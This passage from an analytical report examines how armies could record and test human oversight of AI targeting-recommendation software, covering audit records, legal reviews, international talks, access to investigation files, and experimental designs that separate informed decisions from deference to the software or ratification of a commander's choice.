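The article suggests that units write a record after each strike that used AI, listing the model, its stated confidence, the evidence staff used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. This would help an investigator judge whether anyone checked the target. To show whether staff deferred to the AI or used it to ratify a decision they had already made, the record would also need the time when somebody first proposed the target. In the article's scenario, the ally would probably hold that information, so an Australian investigator might have to ask another government for it.

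### Legal reviews and international talks

Before an army starts using targeting software, a legal review could require the software to keep such records. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun find it unclear how far this requirement covers decision-support systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it covers systems built into weapon platforms and those that influence how armed forces use weapons, which would include most targeting software. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, though the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

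A review done once can also become out of date. The Cove article proposes repeating it when somebody updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. But a commander can lower a threshold without changing the model, and that would not trigger a new review. ICE's points for unlawful entry are an example of how much a change in settings can matter, so such changes would also have to trigger a review.

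International talks mostly leave out decision-support software. The main forum on autonomous weapons is a group of government experts that meets in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Its mandate covers "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". Software that recommends a target to an officer falls outside that mandate, even if the officer does very little. In September 2025, 42 states in the group, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove article.

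Blanchard and Bruun found no international forum dedicated to decision-support systems as of mid-2025. States could add these systems to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and draw on a decade of expertise, but the group would have to either consider only the few systems that most resemble autonomous weapons or take on far more than it can discuss in detail. A new forum could look at AI and data more closely, but it would take years to build up the same knowledge. Its rules might also contradict those from Geneva, because the same software can be decision support in one unit and close to an autonomous weapon in another. States could instead cover decision-support systems in general statements on military AI, which are flexible but would probably include little about what to record.

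Blanchard and Bruun note that measures commonly agreed in the talks on autonomous weapons, such as audit trails and ways to investigate harmful incidents, are also relevant to decision support, so states could build on them. But an audit trail for a weapon might begin when an operator activates the weapon, and for decision support it would have to begin much earlier, when somebody first names a target or sets a threshold.

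### Who may see the records?

Military investigators usually have the best access to records, but they work for the institution they are investigating. Outsiders still cannot read the full report on the Kabul strike, and reportedly few officers could read the interviews about Minab. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that as interactions between people and AI become more complex, it gets harder to trace what information was available and what people ignored. Good logs would make this easier for investigators who are allowed to read them.

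Legislators can demand records but often receive summaries. Kelly's bill would give the congressional defence committees a classified briefing twice a year on trends in the incident repository. That might alert them to a type of software that keeps failing, but it would not let them check whether staff had reserved bombs for a particular building before the software recommended it as a target. Two dozen senators had to ask for the findings on Minab by letter.

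Courts have obtained the most revealing documents described so far, including ICE's June 2017 email. The family of someone killed in a foreign strike would find it much harder to get such evidence. They may not know which country's aircraft dropped the bomb, and the US government can ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret. Trump's memorandum also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

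Some secrecy is justified. If an army revealed that frequently changing phones raises a person's score, fighters would stop doing it. But an independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine the files and publish only counts, such as the number of strikes for which staff reserved weapons before the software recommended the target, which would tell an enemy very little. The reviewer would need copies of the logs that were made at the time of each strike and stored outside the unit, because the people under investigation could edit or delete the originals.

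## What tests built into the work could tell informing from ratifying?

Even complete logs would not show what an officer would have decided about building 14 if the software had recommended nothing. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that once a person has decided a case with an AI's help, nobody can observe how that person would have decided it alone. A headquarters can compare decisions made with and without recommendations by changing how its officers work, at least in exercises. Forensic laboratories, courts and airports have already made such changes.

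### Recording a judgment before the advice

A fingerprint examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed may see a match in a smudged print. Forensic scientists try to prevent this with linear sequential unmasking. Itiel Dror, one of the researchers who developed it, explains in Bond Solon's *Cognitive bias in forensic science* that experts should form a first impression from the raw evidence alone, without even relevant context, and only then consider what else to look at and in what order. The order depends on how objective and relevant each item is and how likely it is to bias them, according to CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a worksheet that laboratories can use in real cases.

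One test would have an analyst at a headquarters assess a proposed target from imagery and intercepted calls, without seeing the software's recommendation or knowing who proposed the target. The system would lock her first entry, such as "command post, 60% sure, no strike", then show her the recommendation and ask her to decide again. If she then writes "90% sure, strike", the recommendation has probably changed her decision. It could hardly have done so if her first entry had been "95% sure, strike".

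The two entries therefore give a measure of influence for each case. They don't show whether she checked the evidence.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether judging first also improves decisions. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three crimes and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, either before or after seeing a mock AI system's rating. The AI's rating contradicted the witnesses in one of the three cases. In that case, 66% of the people who judged first agreed with the witnesses, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's rating first.

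The 74 people who judged first then saw the AI's wrong rating and could confirm or change their answer. Only 32 of them (43%) now gave the right answer, which was not reliably better than the 34% among people who had seen the AI's rating from the start. Another 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, and the other 32 must have chosen "medium". Counting only the people who followed the wrong advice would have missed most of the harm it did. An officer who has to approve or reject a strike cannot choose "medium", so it is hard to say how the same doubt would affect that decision.

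A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. People who recorded a judgment first were more accurate before they saw wrong advice, but afterwards only 31% got all three affected cases right, compared with 30% of those who saw the advice first. Recording a judgment first therefore seems more useful for measuring the effect of advice than for protecting the final decision from it.

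### Withholding the recommendation at random

The Dane County bail trial measured how a risk score influenced a judge's decisions without asking the judge to record anything. As *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes, a court clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. Staff calculated a risk score for every case but gave the judge the printout only if its number was even. Only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up, so a prosecutor could not arrange for the judge to see the score in a particular case.

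In the first year, the judge released 705 of 943 people without a deposit when there was no printout, and 705 of 948 when there was one. The totals barely differ, but slightly updated counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues show two changes that largely cancelled out. Showing the judge a recommendation for release raised releases from 85% to 89%, though that rise could be chance, while showing a recommendation for cash bail raised cash bail demands by about 8 percentage points. A headquarters should likewise compare strike rates separately for buildings the software recommends and those it does not, because the software could change which buildings are struck without changing the total number of strikes.

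A newer trial in four Utah counties is closer to the work of an officer reading a target file. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) examines 9,855 cases in which judges decided whether to release people without holding a hearing, based on a police officer's sworn statement, the charges and whatever criminal history the judges looked up. The published figures imply that when the tool recommended release, judges released about 20% of people without seeing the recommendation and 28% after seeing it. When it did not recommend release, they released about 15% and 16%. The tool had some influence on the judges, who were much harsher than its recommendations, but they still refused most of the releases it recommended.

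In Utah, the researchers assigned people rather than cases to groups, so someone who was arrested twice stayed in the same group. A headquarters would have to assign each building to one group in the same way, because an officer who sees the software's recommendation for a building will remember it when that building comes up again. Officers may also learn what the software usually recommends and guess its recommendation when they aren't shown it. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduced a related problem by looking only at each person's first arrest.

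In the courts, every arrested person comes before a judge with or without a score, but Lavender listed people whom nobody had identified, so an officer would never see the name if staff withheld such a listing. An exercise could deal with this by running two comparisons. Giving officers the same file with or without the words "recommended by the system" would measure the influence of the software's endorsement. Having one team search a district with the software's list and another team without it would measure the software's influence on which targets anyone considers.

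### Planting unsound cases

Airports have tested their staff with false cases for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation agency was introducing software that would show baggage screeners fictional guns and other items at random and record their responses. With this method, called threat image projection, a screener can miss a fictional bomb without endangering anyone. When a screener presses the button to report a weapon, the computer immediately shows whether the weapon was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.

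Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. The system was meant to add a fictional item to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared screeners' scores with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Overall, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for fictional ones. The scores helped identify the better screeners but overstated how well screeners detected real items.

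One reason may be that some of the images look fake. In about one image in six, the item lies at an odd angle or seems to pass through something solid, such as the heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested 83 screeners on such images in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). They estimated that without the odd angles, the share of items missed at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

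To adapt this method for targeting, the organisers of an exercise would take files on sound targets and alter some so that the evidence no longer supports a strike, while leaving the software's recommendation unchanged. They might remove the one intercepted call on which the case depends, or add a recent photograph of a playground to a file on a barracks. The fault has to be visible in the file, since otherwise an officer could reject the target only by luck. Several experienced analysts should read the altered files beforehand and agree that the evidence does not support a strike.

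The difference between officers' approval rates for sound and spoiled files measures how well they distinguish the two. The sound files are as important as the spoiled ones, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms, so their scores would not have shown whether a screener pressed the button too often.

The share of spoiled files matters too. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, which is one reason airports add fictional weapons. If a quarter of the files in an exercise are bad, officers will expect bad files and probably catch a larger share of them than they would in a real campaign where one in 50 was bad.

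### A second reviewer who does not know the answer

A headquarters can also give a second officer the evidence without the recommendation, the first officer's decision or the commander's view. If the second officer rejects many of the files that the first approved, the first was probably approving them for some reason other than the evidence.

*Beyond AI advice* examines a procedure of this kind. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing people's existing answers from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

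| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One person with AI advice chose the right answer | 34% | 80% |
| Independent second person chose the right answer | 71% | 47% |

The second person did worse when the AI was wrong, because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. An army that cared more about avoiding bad strikes than about missing good ones would have less reason to use the procedure to make decisions.

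It would also be a poor test for ratification, because it brings in the second reviewer only after a disagreement. When a commander wants a strike and the software recommends it, nobody calls the second reviewer. Catalonia's prison service has a similar gap. It uses a program called RisCanvi to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and a second official has to validate the result if the first one changes the estimate. But officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, so this rule would leave nearly all estimates without a second check. A headquarters looking for ratification should send the second reviewer a random sample of the cases where the commander and the software agreed.

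The reviewer can only judge what is in the file. If the file on the school in Minab contained an old description of a naval building and no recent image, a careful second officer might have approved the target too. The reviewer would need time to ask for new imagery. The reviewer should probably also come from another unit, since officers who work with a commander can often guess what the commander wants.

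### Which tests have to go together?

None of the four tests can tell all four patterns apart by itself.

| Test | What it measures | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment recorded first | Influence in each case | An informed decision from deference, or ratification from independent agreement |
| Recommendation withheld at random | Average influence | An informed decision from deference, or ratification from independent agreement |
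| Planted unsound cases | Sensitivity to soundness | An informed decision from independent agreement, or deference from ratification |
| Blind second review | Sensitivity to soundness, roughly | An informed decision from independent agreement, or deference from ratification |

Withholding the recommendation would separate deference from ratification, and planted errors would separate ratification from independent agreement, so the organisers need both tests.

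They also need to know which targets the commander already favoured. Suppose they replay several hundred old files, put errors in some, withhold the recommendation from others, and sort them all by whether the commander had asked for the target before the software ran. This table uses invented figures to show how often the headquarters approved each kind of file.

| | Sound file, recommendation shown | Sound file, recommendation withheld | Unsound file, recommendation shown | Unsound file, recommendation withheld |
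|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander already favoured the target | 96% | 94% | 88% | 86% |
| Commander had no view | 90% | 35% | 82% | 8% |

For targets the commander favoured, the recommendation raises approval by two percentage points, and officers approve unsound files nearly as often as sound ones, so they are ratifying the commander's choice. For the other targets, the recommendation raises approval by 55 points if the file is sound and by 74 points if it is unsound, so the officers are deferring to the software. They can spot unsound files, since they approve only 8% of unsound files when there is no recommendation.

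An organiser whose only test was planting errors would have seen officers approve 88% of the unsound files in one group and 82% in the other. That organiser might have ordered the same training for both groups, although only one group's problem comes from trusting the software.

In tests with junior officers, the organisers can assign the commander's preference themselves, which rules out the possibility that favoured targets simply have better evidence behind them. They would tell half the officers that the commander wants building 14, tell the other half nothing, and give everyone the same file.

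### How many cases would a test need?

Suppose officers approve 95% of targets when they see the recommendation, and the organisers want to be able to detect a fall to 85% when they withhold it. A standard approximation is:

cases per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The factor 7.85 sets an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. With rates of 0.95 and 0.85, the formula gives 137, so the organisers need about 140 files with the recommendation and 140 without it.

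Larger effects take far fewer files to detect. If approval fell from 95% to 30%, as it would with the deferring officers in the earlier example, ten files in each group would usually be enough. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% would take about 2,200. A test of reasonable size can therefore show that a recommendation had little influence, but not that it had none. For example, if each group had 140 files and officers approved 95% of both, the true difference could still be about five points in either direction.

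Measuring influence separately for targets the commander favoured and for other targets takes four groups, or 560 files. At 15 minutes each, that is 140 hours, which ten officers could do in two long days. To detect a ten-point difference in influence between favoured and other targets, the organisers would need about twice as many files, because that comparison depends on four uncertain rates instead of two. They would also need more files if officers differed greatly, since 56 decisions by one officer are weaker evidence about a headquarters than 56 decisions by different people.

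Planted errors can reveal a serious problem with fewer files. Suppose an army tolerates officers who approve up to 10% of unsound files, and it gives one officer 20 unsound files. An officer whose true rate was 10% would approve five or more about 4% of the time, so five approvals are a good reason to look more closely, but they don't prove a problem. If the army tested 50 officers with a true rate of 10%, about two would approve at least five by chance. An officer whose true rate was 30% would have about a one in four chance of approving fewer than five.

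Airports have the same difficulty judging individual screeners. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to be tested on about 100 fictional items before the scores were reliable enough for a first indication, and usually on about 200 or more before an airport should use them to send someone for retraining. If an army gave each of ten officers 20 unsound files, it could learn a lot about the headquarters as a whole, but it should be slow to punish any one officer for the result.

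### Would the results hold in a war?

Airports can test screeners with fictional bombs during real work because missing one does no harm. An officer who approves a planted target during a real operation could kill the people inside it. Software could cancel the approval before it reached an aircraft, but the cancellation would have to work every time. Officers who knew some recommendations were false might also hesitate over a real missile launcher. Armies should therefore plant errors only in exercises and in replays of old cases, on systems with no connection to a weapon. Withholding advice is also safer in a replay, since in a real operation the software might be the only source showing that a school is there. Blind second review is the easiest test to use on real strikes because it only adds a check.

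Exercises, like the experiments on advice, lack the pressure of war, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. If officers approve 80% of unsound files in a quiet classroom, an army has little reason to assume they would be stricter in war, although some might be more careful when real lives are at stake. If they approve only 5%, they might still do much worse in war. Organisers can recreate some of the pressure for half of the officers, by giving them 20 seconds for each file or having a general ask them every hour for more targets, and compare their results with those of the other half.

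People may also behave better when they know someone is watching. The airport screeners knew the system was monitoring them, and their scores still predicted their results on the covert tests. Monitoring should distort a comparison less than it distorts a single score. If it makes officers reject ten more targets in every 100, whether or not they see a recommendation, the measured influence of the recommendation stays the same. But it could make officers seem better at catching unsound files than they usually are, so the army should treat their score on planted errors as a best case.

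Officers may also learn to recognise the test. The screeners' scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. They recommend replacing the easy images when the average score approaches 90%. An army that reused its spoiled files every year would have the same problem, particularly if promotions depended on the results.

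Writing down a first judgment may also make people cling to it. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight of them recorded their answers before seeing an AI's, and then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI had disagreed. The other 11, who saw the AI's answers from the start, were more likely to want a colleague's opinion about a disagreement. Some of the first group's firmness was misplaced, because the AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%).

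The 11 who saw the AI's answers from the start were somewhat more likely to report a finding that the AI had flagged (71% against 65%), but the experiment does not show that recording first made the others stubborn, since people often reject good advice anyway. For critical findings, which needed immediate care, the rates were nearly the same (67% and 65%). Recording first took no longer overall, but both groups typically spent more than two minutes on each image, far more than an officer with 20 seconds for each name.

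If recording a judgment hardens an officer's opinion, a test that asks for one before showing the recommendation will make recommendations look less influential than they are in normal work. Organisers could measure this effect by asking only half the officers to record a judgment first and comparing their final decisions with those of the other half. They could also keep the first answers private, so that nobody has to defend them in front of the staff.

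The most difficult problem is that a commander may hear the recommendation informally before recording a choice. An analyst might mention that the system recommends building 14, and ten minutes later the commander might record a wish to strike it. The record would show that the choice came before the recommendation, even though the software had prompted it, so deference would look like ratification. Informal advice also weakens tests that withhold recommendations at random. If the true influence is 65 points but officers hear about the recommendation in 40% of the cases where it should be hidden, the measured influence falls to 39 points.

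In a replay, organisers can prevent most leaks by running the software only after the officers have locked in their first answers. In a live exercise, they could ask officers to guess recommendations they have not been shown. If officers in the headquarters guess much better than officers elsewhere who have read the same files, the recommendations have probably leaked. The comparison is needed because the evidence in the files may make the answer obvious even without a leak.
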